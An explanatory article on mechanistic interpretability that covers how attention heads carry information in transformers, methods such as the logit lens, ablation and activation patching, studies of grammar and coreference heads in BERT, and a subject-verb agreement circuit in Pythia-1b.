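# How attention heads carry facts from subject to answer in language models

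## How a sentence passes through a language model

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives every possible next word a probability. Given "Paris is the capital of", it predicts "France". Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer computes the next word from the numbers it holds at the last word of the prompt, which here is "of". Since "of" has no specific connection to France, information from "Paris", four words earlier, has to reach that position.

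Attention heads are the only components of a transformer that move information between words; the others work on one word at a time. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) infer in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* that if the prediction depends on information from an earlier word, that information must have passed through attention. Explaining how a model answers a factual prompt is therefore largely a matter of finding which heads read "Paris", at what stage, and what they copy from it.

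Training sets the numbers inside a language model automatically, so nobody writes down the procedure it uses to complete a sentence. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover that procedure from the numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this work to reverse engineering a compiled program into readable source code. When a model completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France", researchers call "Paris" the subject, "is the capital of" the relation and "France" the answer. To complete the sentence correctly, the model has to produce the attribute of Paris that fits the relation, not another one such as the Seine or the Eiffel Tower.

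### Tokens, vectors and layers

A model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The words of the Paris prompt are common enough to be one token each, so the prompt has five positions. Rarer names are split into several tokens. In an example from Geva and colleagues, the name of the sprinter Pietro Mennea becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea".

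The model first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that it learned for that token in training. The list has 1,600 entries in the largest version of GPT-2 and 2,560 in Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google. From then on every position holds one running vector, the residual stream, and the model changes it layer by layer (48 layers in the largest GPT-2, 34 in Gemma-3-4B). Each layer computes two updates and adds them on:

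new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Because layers add to the vector instead of replacing it, a late layer can use information that an early layer added. Elhage and colleagues describe this vector, the residual stream, as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Information stays there unless a later layer deletes it, which does happen and causes problems further on.

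The MLP output comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, which in the original transformer expands a vector of 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero, and compresses the result back to 512. The layer processes each position separately, so at "of" it has no access to the vector at "Paris". In most models, the MLP layer works on the vector after attention has updated it. GPT-J and the Pythia models, which researchers often use to study factual recall, compute the attention and MLP updates from the same input.

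After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at "of" by the unembedding matrix to get one raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The probabilities therefore depend only on the differences between logits. For example, adding 1 to the logit of "France" multiplies its probability relative to any other token by about 2.7.

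### Inside one attention head

Each layer has several attention heads, 12 per layer in the smallest GPT-2, and they work in parallel. A head has four learned matrices, Q, K, V and O, for query, key, value and output. Write xᵢ for the vector at the position where the head is working, say "of", and xⱼ for the vector at a position it can read, say "Paris". The head first computes a score for every position it can read:

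score(i, j) = (Q xᵢ) · (K xⱼ) / √d

The dot product is large when the query from "of" and the key from "Paris" point in similar directions. Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, often 64 or 128. Vaswani and colleagues divided by its square root because they suspected that very large scores would leave the model with almost no signal to learn from. A softmax then converts the scores into weights that sum to one:

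weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / Σₖ exp(score(i, k))

These weights are the head's attention pattern. Finally the head passes each vector through V and O, and adds up the results in proportion to the weights:

output(i) = Σⱼ weight(i, j) × O V xⱼ

Because Q and K appear only in the scores and V and O only in the output, Elhage and colleagues divide a head into two parts. The QK circuit determines which positions the head reads, and the OV circuit determines what it copies or transforms from them. To show that this division matters, they propose running a model twice, first to record its attention patterns and then with those patterns frozen. In the small attention-only models they study, the logits on the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, so all the nonlinear behaviour comes from the choice of where to read. A head that answers the Paris prompt would need a QK circuit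 that scores "Paris" highly and an OV circuit that turns a city into its country, and a head could easily have one without the other.

The model adds up the outputs of separate heads. Vaswani and colleagues described it as joining the output vectors of a layer's heads end to end and multiplying the result by one large matrix, but Elhage and colleagues point out that this is algebraically the same as giving each head its own O matrix and summing. A researcher can therefore calculate what one head contributed, and even what it contributed through one source token, because each head's output is itself a sum over positions. But a head can also use what heads in earlier layers wrote, both in choosing where to read and in what it copies, which researchers call composition.

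The causal mask limits each head to the current token and the ones before it. A head working at "of" can read all five tokens, including "of" itself, while one working at "Paris", the first token, can read only "Paris". The model applies the mask by setting the score of every later position to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes that position's weight exactly zero. Without the mask, a model in training could read the next word it was supposed to predict.

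Because of the mask, nothing at a position can depend on what follows, so the vectors at "Paris" are the same whether the text continues "is the capital of" or "is a city on the river". Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) point out in *Summing Up The Facts* that if the model loads facts about Paris onto that token, a step usually called subject enrichment, it does so before the relation has appeared. The model can therefore combine the subject and the relation only at a later position, and the last position has to produce the answer. When a name is split into several tokens, only the last of these can read the whole name, which is why so many experiments concentrate on this last subject token.

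### One head with invented numbers

Suppose that a head working at "of" gives the five tokens the scores below. The numbers are invented and come from no real model.

| Token | Score | exp(score) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 4 | 54.6 | 0.905 |
| is | 0 | 1.0 | 0.017 |
| the | 0 | 1.0 | 0.017 |
| capital | 1 | 2.7 | 0.045 |
| of | 0 | 1.0 | 0.017 |

The exponentials sum to about 60.3, and dividing each by that total gives the weights. "Paris" scores three points higher than "capital", so it gets about twenty times the weight. Suppose that, at full weight, the OV circuit's output for "Paris" would add 5 logits to "France". At the actual weight of 0.905, the head adds about 4.5 logits through that token. This alone multiplies the probability of "France" by about ninety relative to any token whose logit the head leaves unchanged.

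Either circuit can reduce the head's contribution to the logit for "France". If the score for "Paris" drops from 4 to 1, its weight falls to 0.32 and the contribution falls to 1.6 logits. If the score stays at 4 but the OV circuit writes something unrelated to "France", such as that the subject is a proper noun, the contribution is zero. The attention pattern in the second case is still the same as the one in the table.

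### Why a high attention weight proves little

A dark cell running from "of" to "Paris" in an attention heat map of this sentence may not explain how the model reaches its answer. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to read still has to put its weight somewhere, and in trained models it mostly goes to the first token. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a measurement on a model with 15 billion parameters in which the first token received 46.7% of attention on average across layers, and 83% in one layer. The causal mask probably helps to explain why the weight goes there. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) notes that every later position can read the first token, while that token can read no other, which makes it a stable place to put surplus weight.

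The weight that a head puts on the first token in this way has little effect. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026), building on earlier analyses, treats the value vector at that token as approximately zero, so a head can give it nearly all of its weight and still add almost nothing to the residual stream. In "Paris is the capital of", the subject is the first token unless something precedes it. When it is first, a dark cell at "Paris" in an attention map could belong to a head that fetches the country or to one that is idle. Many models insert a start marker, which moves the subject out of first position. Chughtai and colleagues begin their prompts with "Fact:", which has the same effect, though they do so mainly because it slightly improves the model's accuracy. Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, deal with part of the problem by multiplying each attention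 weight by the length of that token's value vector.

*Attention is not Explanation* (2019) tested whether attention weights agree with other measures of a word's importance, and whether different weights would have changed a model's prediction. A reply, *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), summarises the findings it disputes: the weights did not correlate strongly with the other measures, and a deliberate search found very different weights that left the predictions nearly unchanged. These results came from models with additive attention, an older scoring method, so they do not settle anything about a particular head in GPT-2. But in GPT-2 too, a pattern showing that a head reads "Paris" when the model predicts "France" is only a correlation. To show that the reading caused the prediction, a researcher has to change something inside the model and run it again.

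### Reading vectors as words

Researchers can use the logit lens to inspect the vectors before changing anything. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced this method in the post *interpreting GPT*. It multiplies the running vector at a middle layer by the unembedding matrix, as though the model had finished. Applied at "of", it gives a ranked list of next words after each layer, showing the layer at which "France" rises to the top. In GPT-2, the lists typically go from nonsense in the earliest layers, to words of roughly the right type, to good guesses well before the final layer.

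The logit lens assumes that middle layers store information in the same format as the last one, which is often false. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) gives a sample text on which the logit lens shows nothing interpretable before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. The paper proposes the tuned lens, which learns a separate correction for each layer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a more recent alternative, the Jacobian lens. It measures how a small change to the vector at a given layer would alter the words the model produces at that position and later ones, averaged over many texts. It gives meaningful readings in earlier layers than the logit lens, although roughly the first third of the model remains mostly unreadable.

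A lens can show that a word is recoverable from a vector, but not that the model uses it. Information may also be present when the lens fails to show it. Zahedi and colleagues found a clear example in Gemma-3-4B, on prompts that ask for the opposite of a word. At layer 4, the Jacobian lens ranked the word only about 200th at its own position. Yet when they replaced the entire vector there with the vector for a different word, the model gave the opposite of the new word in 80% of cases.

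Direct logit attribution applies the same conversion to the output of a single component. The final vector is the sum of everything the layers wrote, and the unembedding is linear if the rescaling just before it is held constant, so each logit splits into separate contributions. Chughtai and colleagues also split each head's contribution by source token. In the invented example, the 4.5 logits for "France" through "Paris" are a contribution of this kind.

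Direct logit attribution measures the direct route from a component to the output. If an early head writes something that a later head needs to find "Paris", the method gives the early head no credit for it. The method can also credit a head with an effect it doesn't have. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) studied a four-layer model in which six third-layer heads remove about 91% of what one first-layer head has written. On the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the method still credits the first-layer head with favouring "bottom" over "top". When Janiak and colleagues fed that head unrelated text, its apparent contribution did not change, so it could not have been responding to the sentence.

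Contributions to a model's prediction often appear to cancel each other out. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) added up the contributions to the predicted token in 18 models and found that the total against it was typically seven times as large as the net result. A large positive contribution from one head is therefore weak evidence that the model would have answered differently without that head.

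### Changing the model and running it again

Ablation is the simplest intervention. The researcher removes a component's output, either by setting it to zero or by replacing it with its average over many texts, and checks whether "France" becomes less likely. The average usually works better, because a vector of zeros may be unlike anything that later layers normally receive. If "France" becomes much less likely, the component mattered, but ablation does not show how. An attention head, for example, might have carried information about the country or merely the fact that the text is in English.

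A prediction can survive the ablation of a component that normally contributes to it, because other components can compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when one attention layer is removed, another often compensates, including in factual recall. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, confirmed this for single heads in several model families, on ordinary training text. The compensation was incomplete and varied considerably between prompts, sometimes exceeding the original effect. Ablation therefore tends to understate a head's normal contribution, by an amount that is hard to predict.

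Activation patching is more selective because it compares two prompts. A researcher runs "Rome is the capital of" and saves the internal vectors. They then run "Paris is the capital of" and replace the vector at one place, such as the output of one head at "of", with the saved vector from the Rome run. If the model now predicts "Italy", that place carries information that differs between the prompts. What the prompts share, such as the language and the relation, stays constant. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) shows how the choice of prompts determines what one finds. For example, comparing "The Colosseum is in" with a prompt about the Louvre shows where the model processes the landmark, while comparing it with an Italian translation shows where the model processes the language of the text.

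The direction of copying also matters. If the Paris run loses the answer "France" when a Rome vector is copied in, that suggests the original vector was necessary. Copying a Paris vector into the Rome run and getting "France" suggests that the Paris vector was sufficient. The two tests can disagree. When two heads each carry the country and either is enough, corrupting one changes nothing, so a search for necessary components misses both. A search for sufficient components misses signals that produce the answer only together, because restoring just one has no effect.

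Zahedi and colleagues used prompts similar to the Paris prompt, which list five countries with their capitals and then name a new country. In a prompt ending with Russia, they replaced the vector for "Russia" with the vector for "Japan" from an otherwise identical prompt, one layer at a time. When they did this at any layer up to 21 of 34, the model answered "Tokyo". From layer 22 onward, it answered "Moscow" despite the replacement, which implies that the information needed for the answer had already moved from the country token to later positions.

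A patching result applies only to the prompts compared, and extending it to others requires a test. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) point out in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that patching one place at a time generally cannot show whether a head's effect would stay the same if an earlier head changed. For example, if patching a head shifts an answer by half a logit, that head may contribute a different amount once an earlier head has changed. They tested this directly on one pair of heads in GPT-2 and found that the later head's effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run, though they call the result exploratory.

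Finally, attention knockout blocks the direct connection between two positions. Geva and colleagues set the score from "of" to "Paris" to minus infinity in every head at chosen layers, just as the causal mask does for later words. This leaves the vector at "Paris" unchanged and available to other positions. If "France" becomes much less likely, then important information was moving directly from "Paris" to "of" at those layers. Patching shows where information sits. Knockout adds to this by showing when the information moves, but it can't identify the information on its own.

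Blocking an attention connection also scales up the head's remaining weights by the same factor, because the softmax makes them sum to one again, as *WISH* (2026) derives for heads in models that process images and text. In the invented example, blocking "Paris" raises the weight on "capital" from 0.045 to about 0.48. Some of the change in the prediction might then come from the larger weight on "capital" rather than the loss of "Paris". Blocking also closes only the direct connection, so a fact that first moves from "Paris" to "capital" and then to "of" can still reach the end of the sentence.

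## Heads that match grammar and coreference in BERT

The first large case for specialised attention heads came from observing attention patterns, without intervening on the model. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) examined the 144 heads of BERT, a transformer Google released in 2018, and found that some closely follow particular grammatical relations. BERT had learned from 3.3 billion tokens of English text, without any labels for grammar.

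BERT is trained mainly to predict words masked out of a text. Unlike GPT-2, it has no causal mask, so a head can attend to words on both sides of its position. In "Paris is the capital of [MASK], a country in Europe", a head at [MASK] can attend to "Europe". The vector at "Paris" can also take in "capital", so facts about the city and the relation may mix at the subject, which GPT-2's causal mask prevents. A head found in BERT may therefore have no counterpart in a model that predicts the next word.

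### Each head as a classifier

Clark and colleagues used Wall Street Journal sentences annotated with the grammatical relations between words. For each word, they found the other word that a head gave the most weight and checked whether the two had a given grammatical relation. In "The company sold its factory", a head that tracks direct objects should link "factory" to "sold". They trained nothing on top of BERT for this test, so any match had to come from the head's own weights.

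Some relations are easy to find from word position alone. A determiner such as "the" often comes directly before its noun, so a rule that always picks the next word is right 51.7% of the time. Clark and colleagues compared the best head for each relation with the best rule that picks a word at a fixed distance. In their notation, head 8-10 is the tenth head of layer 8.

| Relation | Example | Best head | Accuracy | Best fixed-distance rule |
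|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | the, factory | 8-11 | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object and verb | factory, sold | 8-10 | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Passive auxiliary and verb | was, sold | 4-10 | 82.5% | 40.5% |
| Possessive and noun | its, factory | 7-6 | 80.5% | 47.7% |
| Preposition and object | in, Paris | 9-6 | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Noun modifier and noun | car, factory | 4-10 | 70.4% | 70.2% |
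| Subject and verb | company, sold | 8-2 | 58.5% | 45.5% |

The head for direct objects beats its fixed rule by 47 points, too large a gap to explain by picking the best of 144 heads, but the head for noun modifiers does no better than always choosing the next word. No single head does well across all grammatical relations. The best reaches 34.5%, against 26.3% for a fixed rule. The determiner head depends on BERT's ability to attend to later words, since the noun comes after "the". A direct object usually follows its verb, so a head like 8-10 could exist in GPT-2, which attends only to earlier words.

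When the relation doesn't apply, head 8-10 mostly attends to a separator token that marks the end of a passage. This token receives more than half of all attention in layers 6 to 10. Clark and colleagues calculated that, from layer 5 onward, a small change in the attention to this token would alter BERT's predictions very little. They suggest that heads attend to the separator when their function doesn't apply. The first token plays much the same role in later models.

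BERT's attention heads together capture more grammar than any single head. Clark and colleagues trained a small classifier on the attention patterns of all the heads, along with standard word vectors. It correctly identified the word that each word grammatically depends on 77% of the time, compared with 58% for a similar classifier that used only the word vectors and the distances between words.

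### Finding what a pronoun refers to

Two expressions corefer when they refer to the same thing. In "Paris is the capital of France. It lies on the Seine", the pronoun "it" corefers with "Paris", its antecedent. Coreference matters for factual recall because a text often names its subject once and then uses a pronoun, so a model completing "It lies on the" has to somehow connect "it" to Paris.

Clark and colleagues tested this on a standard collection of annotated documents, which they cut to 128 tokens. For each expression that referred back to something, they checked whether a head gave the most weight to one of the expression's antecedents. Head 5-4 did so 65% of the time. Choosing the nearest other mention was right 27% of the time, and choosing the nearest mention with the same main word was right 52% of the time. A hand-written system with rules for matching words, number, gender and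 person reached 69%, and was slightly better than head 5-4 on pronouns, names and ordinary nouns. A neural network built for coreference scored 83%, but it was tested on full documents, so the comparison is rough.

A single head nearly matches a hand-written system, which is striking because the model was never trained on coreference labels. But 128 tokens is only a few sentences. *Human-Like Anaphor Resolution in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2021 study by Pandit and Hou in which heads in BERT's higher layers also linked expressions to their antecedents, but more weakly when the two were six to ten sentences apart.

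### How many heads a model can lose

A head can match a grammatical relation perfectly without affecting the model's output. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) addressed this problem in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* by removing heads from translation models. In these models, an encoder with 48 heads in six layers reads the English sentence in both directions, and a decoder writes the translation.

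Voita and colleagues first estimated how much each head contributed to the output, then looked for patterns among the important ones. They found three types:

- Positional heads give their largest weight to the word directly before or after the current one at least 90% of the time.
- Syntactic heads follow a grammatical relation at least 10% more accurately than a fixed-distance rule. In a model trained on film subtitles, the best head linked objects to their verbs with 84% accuracy, against 46% for the rule.
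- One head in the first layer picks out rare words. In the subtitle model it pointed to the rarest token in 66% of sentences, leaving aside those made up entirely of very common words.

To remove heads, they multiplied each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1, and trained the model further with a penalty on open gates:

total loss = translation loss + λ × Σᵢ P(gate i is not zero)

Raising λ closes more gates. The penalty uses probabilities because a count of open gates changes in whole-number steps and so provides no useful gradient for training. In practice, nearly every gate ended up fully open or fully closed.

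Voita and colleagues removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads from an English–Russian news translation model, and its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations out of 100, fell by 0.15. On subtitles, they kept only four heads and the score fell by 0.25. Heads with recognisable functions tended to be removed last, and a subtitle model with 17 heads left still had every type. This is better evidence than an attention map that such heads matter for translation.

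The other 38 heads may still have been useful in the original model. The encoder kept training while the gates closed, so the remaining heads could learn the functions of the removed ones, and some positional heads did begin to follow grammatical relations as well. Models trained from scratch with the same small set of heads translated worse than the pruned ones, which suggests that the extra heads help during training even if the finished model doesn't need them.

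Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed attention heads without retraining the models. In a large English–French translation model with 96 encoder heads, only eight made a statistically significant difference when removed one at a time, and removing any one of four of those eight improved the translations. Most layers could run on a single head. In BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, every layer could do so when the others were left intact. The clearest exception was the translation model's last layer of attention from the French decoder to the English sentence, where keeping only one head lowered the BLEU score by more than 13 points.

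Removing heads from the whole model at once was much more damaging. Michel and colleagues could remove about 20% of the heads in the translation model and 40% in BERT before performance fell noticeably, and then it dropped sharply. When BERT classified the sentiment of film reviews, they could remove up to 60%. The contrast with the single removals suggests that many heads are dispensable only while others remain to do similar work. Later ablation studies found the same kind of compensation in models that predict the next word.

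Theoretical work suggests why specialised and removable heads might occur together. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) argues that separate heads reduce interference between relations that a model stores in the same vectors. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) found that, in a simplified mathematical model, roughly one head per hidden feature was enough and the rest could be removed. This result applies to variants of attention in which an irrelevant head can reduce its weights instead of spreading them over irrelevant words.

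### Does attention explain a prediction?

In 2019, researchers disputed whether attention explains a model's prediction, partly over cases like a film review that a classifier rates as negative. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace show that the classifier's attention highlights "waste", which looks like a sensible reason for the rating, but that weights highlighting "was" produce the same score. Randomly shuffling the weights typically changed the score by only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

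On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention weights and the words' measured effect on the output was about 0.37, where 1 would be perfect agreement. It rose to about 0.65 in a simpler model that processed each word separately before attention. Jain and Wallace suspect that the correlation is lower in the main model because its recurrent network mixes information from the whole review into the vector at each word. Transformers also mix information across words, so by the middle layers, a head that reads from the position of "Paris" may be reading information that came from another word.

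Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepting the correlation results but objecting to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had searched separately for each text and bypassed the part of the model that computes attention, so perhaps no trained model would produce the weights they found. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained complete models to copy the original model's predictions while attending as differently as possible. They succeeded, though their weights differed less from the original model's than those Jain and Wallace had found.

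They then tested whether the weights carried useful information by using them in a simpler network that processed each word in isolation. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 out of 1 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative weights. The attention layer had evidently learned something about which words matter. On a news dataset, the original model did almost as well with equal weights (0.960) as with learned ones (0.964), so changing the weights there could reveal little about attention.

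The two papers are largely compatible. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a reader, from a faithful one, which describes what the model did, and they advise caution about treating attention alone as a faithful explanation. Clark and colleagues avoid much of the dispute because they ask what BERT has learned, and a head that attends to direct objects is evidence of learning even if a given prediction doesn't use it. Explaining why a model answers "France" requires stronger evidence that shows how the model produced the answer, so researchers turned to ablation and patching.

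*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) measured attention in models told not to use a certain word. In the cases where the models were most inclined to use it, the word received about the same share of attention whether they used it (1.1%) or complied (1.2%). These figures are averages over heads, however, and could hide a difference in a few of them.

### Causal tests in models that predict the next word

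Little causal work exists on coreference heads in next-word models, and the closest studies date from 2026. Grammar has received somewhat more attention, including causal tests of how a verb agrees with its subject. *Cognitive Mirrors* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a trained classifier to select heads associated with eight abilities, including analysing sentence structure, and then almost silenced those heads. In Yi-1.5-6B, none of the answers to syntax questions stayed close to the original, compared with 60% after silencing the same number of random heads. In the larger Yi-1.5-9B, the gap was smaller, 40% against 60%. Answering questions about grammar is also a different task from linking an object to its verb.

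Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2026) study heads closer to those that Clark and colleagues described in *A Circuit for Plural Reference*. They gave models such as Qwen3-1.7B the prompt "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at", where "them" is a likely next word. Replacing "sister" with "bike" makes "her" more likely. They copied individual heads' outputs from the bike prompt into the sister prompt and looked for heads where this made "them" less likely. They also used path patching, which holds later components at their original values to isolate a head's direct effect.

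Dang and colleagues found three groups of heads. Some link "he" to "John" and "her" to "Mary", as head 5-4 might in BERT. Others connect the members of the pair "Mary and her sister". The last group attends from the end of the prompt to the people concerned and directly affects the choice of pronoun. The interventions show that these heads influence the choice, but the team inferred each group's role largely from its attention patterns, so the older caution still applies to those descriptions. The prompts also follow a few templates and test singular against plural, a much narrower task than finding antecedents in ordinary documents.

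A correct pronoun can also come from a shortcut. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) used passages that call a technician "they" and then a customer "she", after which the model has to choose a pronoun for the technician. It could recall the pronoun given for the technician, repeat the most recent one, or follow the stereotype that technicians are men. Trinley and colleagues swapped parts of the internal vectors between prompts and showed that each of the three mechanisms could change the answer. A combination of them accounted for 91% to 99.5% of the models' behaviour.

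Their analysis of attention heads found two competing routes. The localised route copies the occupation and its pronoun as a unit, and the model uses it for both correct binding and the stereotype. The other route is spread more widely through the model and repeats the most recent pronoun as a word. If the technician in the passage is "he" and no other pronoun intervenes, correct binding, the stereotype and repetition all give the same answer, so it is impossible to tell from the output alone which one the model used.

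## Carrying singular or plural from subject to verb

In "The keys to the cabinet are", a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would predict "is". Such prompts distinguish the correct mechanism from at least one shortcut, which many pronoun prompts fail to do. They also resemble the Paris prompt, because the word that determines the answer comes early and the model predicts the verb later, at "cabinet". To predict "are", the model has to encode at "keys" that the subject is plural, move that information to "cabinet", and use it to favor plural verbs.

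In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) followed these steps in Pythia-1b and found that a single attention head moves most of the singular-or-plural information from subject to verb. They also found that the model relied on different heads earlier in training, when it was already getting the verbs right.

### Earlier searches for the mechanism

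In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021), Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues switched subjects between singular and plural, ran GPT-2 on the changed sentences, and copied internal values one at a time into a run on the original sentence. When the verb directly followed its subject, the effects grew steadily towards the last layers. When even one adverb came between them, the effects peaked in the first layer and again in the upper-middle layers, which suggested a second mechanism for agreement at a distance. The same test on whole attention heads gave no consistent pattern. In GPT-2 Small, the positive and negative effects nearly cancelled, and the team thought they might be noise.

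Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, found a clearer result in Gemma 2B, a small Google model. They patched the output of every head at the last position, and one head had a much larger effect than the rest. This head writes whether the subject is singular or plural along a single direction, and neurons in later MLP layers use it to raise the logits of singular or plural verbs. Adding the direction found in English to the head's output on Spanish sentences changed the predicted verb from singular to plural. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found similar heads in two related Gemma models.

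A search limited to attention heads can still fail. In *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2*, Africa (2025) looked for a set of heads that could choose the verb while the other heads received values from unrelated prompts. For plural subjects such as "Alice and Bob", a set of 23 heads chose correctly 53% of the time, barely better than guessing, compared with 88% for the full model. Africa suggests that MLP layers may hold some of the information, but warns that the search added heads one by one and could have missed combinations.

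### Measuring necessity and sufficiency

Yao and colleagues studied Pythia-1b, which has 16 layers of eight heads, and ten versions of the smaller Pythia-410m, each trained from a different random seed. Their prompts come in pairs that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, such as "The guard near the doctors" and "The guards near the doctors". They used 400 pairs to search for components and another 192 to test them. A model gets a pair right only if it gives the correct verb the higher probability for both prompts, so a model that always prefers "is" scores zero.

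They call one sentence of each pair the base and the other the source. Their basic measure is the agreement gap, which for a base sentence that needs "are" is:

gap = average of log( P(are) / P(is) )

The gap is the natural log of a ratio between two verbs' probabilities, with the verb that fits the base sentence always in the numerator. In the fully trained Pythia-1b, the gap was +3.48 on base sentences, so the correct verb was typically about 32 times as probable as the wrong one. On the source sentences, where the other verb is correct, the gap was −3.48.

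A component's necessity is the share of the gap that disappears when researchers replace its output with its average output. This replacement removes the component's information about whether this particular subject is singular or plural.

necessity = (base gap − gap after averaging) / base gap

To test whether a component is sufficient, they copy its values from the source sentence into the base run and measure how far the gap moves towards the source sentence's gap.

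sufficiency = (base gap − gap after copying) / (base gap − source gap)

A component is 100% necessary if the model no longer prefers either verb once the component's output is replaced with its average. It is 100% sufficient if copying its output has the same effect as changing the subject itself.

### Ten neurons, one head and eight neurons

Each MLP layer in Pythia-1b has 8,192 neurons, which are the numbers in its expanded vector. For each neuron, the layer adds a learned vector to the residual stream in proportion to the neuron's value. Yao and colleagues ranked the neurons by each one's value times an estimate of how much a small change in that value would alter the agreement gap. They then tested the top-ranked neurons by intervening on them.

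The final circuit starts with ten neurons at the subject, spread over MLP layers 1 to 12 (layers and heads are numbered from 0). These neurons detect plurals; one in layer 5, for example, averages 3.31 on plural nouns and about −0.10 on both singular nouns and words that aren't nouns. This part of the circuit therefore represents singular mostly as the absence of a plural signal.

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) reached a similar conclusion using sparse autoencoders, which break internal vectors into features. In the tiny Pythia-70m, removing plural features from a noun made the model produce singular verbs, while removing the corresponding singular features had less effect. Two larger models gave similar results. Finlayson and colleagues had suggested that GPT-2 treats plural verbs as the default, because English adds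 an ending to singular verbs, as in "walks". The default may therefore be singular for nouns but plural for verbs.

Head 7 of layer 13 then carries the subject's number to the last position. In "The keys to the cabinet", that position is "cabinet", the distracting noun, and the head adds the information that "keys" is plural to the vector there. It gets most of its information from the subject and about half as much from the preposition. A preposition has no number of its own, so earlier heads must already have copied the subject's number to it, a step the circuit doesn't cover.

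The last part is eight neurons at the last position, in layers 14 and 15. Three promote the correct verb. One of these is active after plural subjects and promotes "are", "were" and "have", and another is active after singular subjects and promotes "is", "was" and "has". The other five neurons work against the correct verb, and replacing their activations with averages widens the agreement gap by 24.7%. Yao and colleagues don't explain why the model has neurons that oppose each other, although contributions that partly cancel seem to be common in language models.

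Averaging out the whole circuit reduces the gap from 3.48 to 0.76:

necessity = (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48 = 78%

Copying in its values from the source sentence moves the gap from 3.48 to −2.29:

sufficiency = (3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48) = 83%

After the copying, the model typically gives the wrong verb about ten times the probability of the right one, even though the subject in the prompt hasn't changed. The head alone accounts for much of this, with 67% necessity and 68% sufficiency. When Yao and colleagues instead intervened on the head and every neuron in the same MLP layers and positions, about 6,000 times as many neurons, necessity reached only 83% and sufficiency 88%.

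They also kept the circuit unchanged and replaced all the other neurons in those layers with values from random sentences. The gap was 3.68 when the subjects of these sentences had the same number and 3.54 when they had the opposite number. The neurons outside the circuit therefore carry little additional information about number, at least in the layers and positions the team included.

### A single dimension inside the head

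Head 7 of layer 13 produces a vector of 256 numbers, which its output matrix then transforms. Yao and colleagues trained a search procedure to find one direction in this vector along which copying only that component would switch the verb. On the test sentences, the direction had 71% necessity and 71% sufficiency, slightly more than the entire head. The other 255 dimensions scored about −5% and −3%, so they weakly opposed agreement. The head therefore contributes to this task through something close to a single number, positive for one form of the subject and negative for the other.

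A single direction also controls agreement in other models. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, found one in the late layers of six models, from GPT-2 Small to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. On "The key next to the cabinets", reversing a model's activation along this direction lowered the probability of "is" from 51% to 1% and raised the probability of "are" from 6% to 75%. Repeating the intervention while GPT-2 Medium generated text made it continue the Declaration of Independence with "all men is created equal". Schiffman changed the whole vector at the last token, so these results support the idea of a one-dimensional signal but don't show which heads write it.

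### Where the circuit works and where it fails

Yao and colleagues built the circuit from sentences with a prepositional phrase, then tested it on other types of sentences. To test it on natural text, they took 80 sentences from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and wrote a second version of each with the opposite grammatical number.

| Sentence type | Example | Necessity | Sufficiency |
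|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | The guard near the doctors | 78% | 83% |
| Relative clause about the subject | The guard that liked the doctor | 86% | 89% |
| Relative clause with its own subject | The guard that the doctor liked | 76% | 80% |
| No distracting noun | The guard | 67% | 78% |
| WikiText | The walls of the nave | 73% | 82% |

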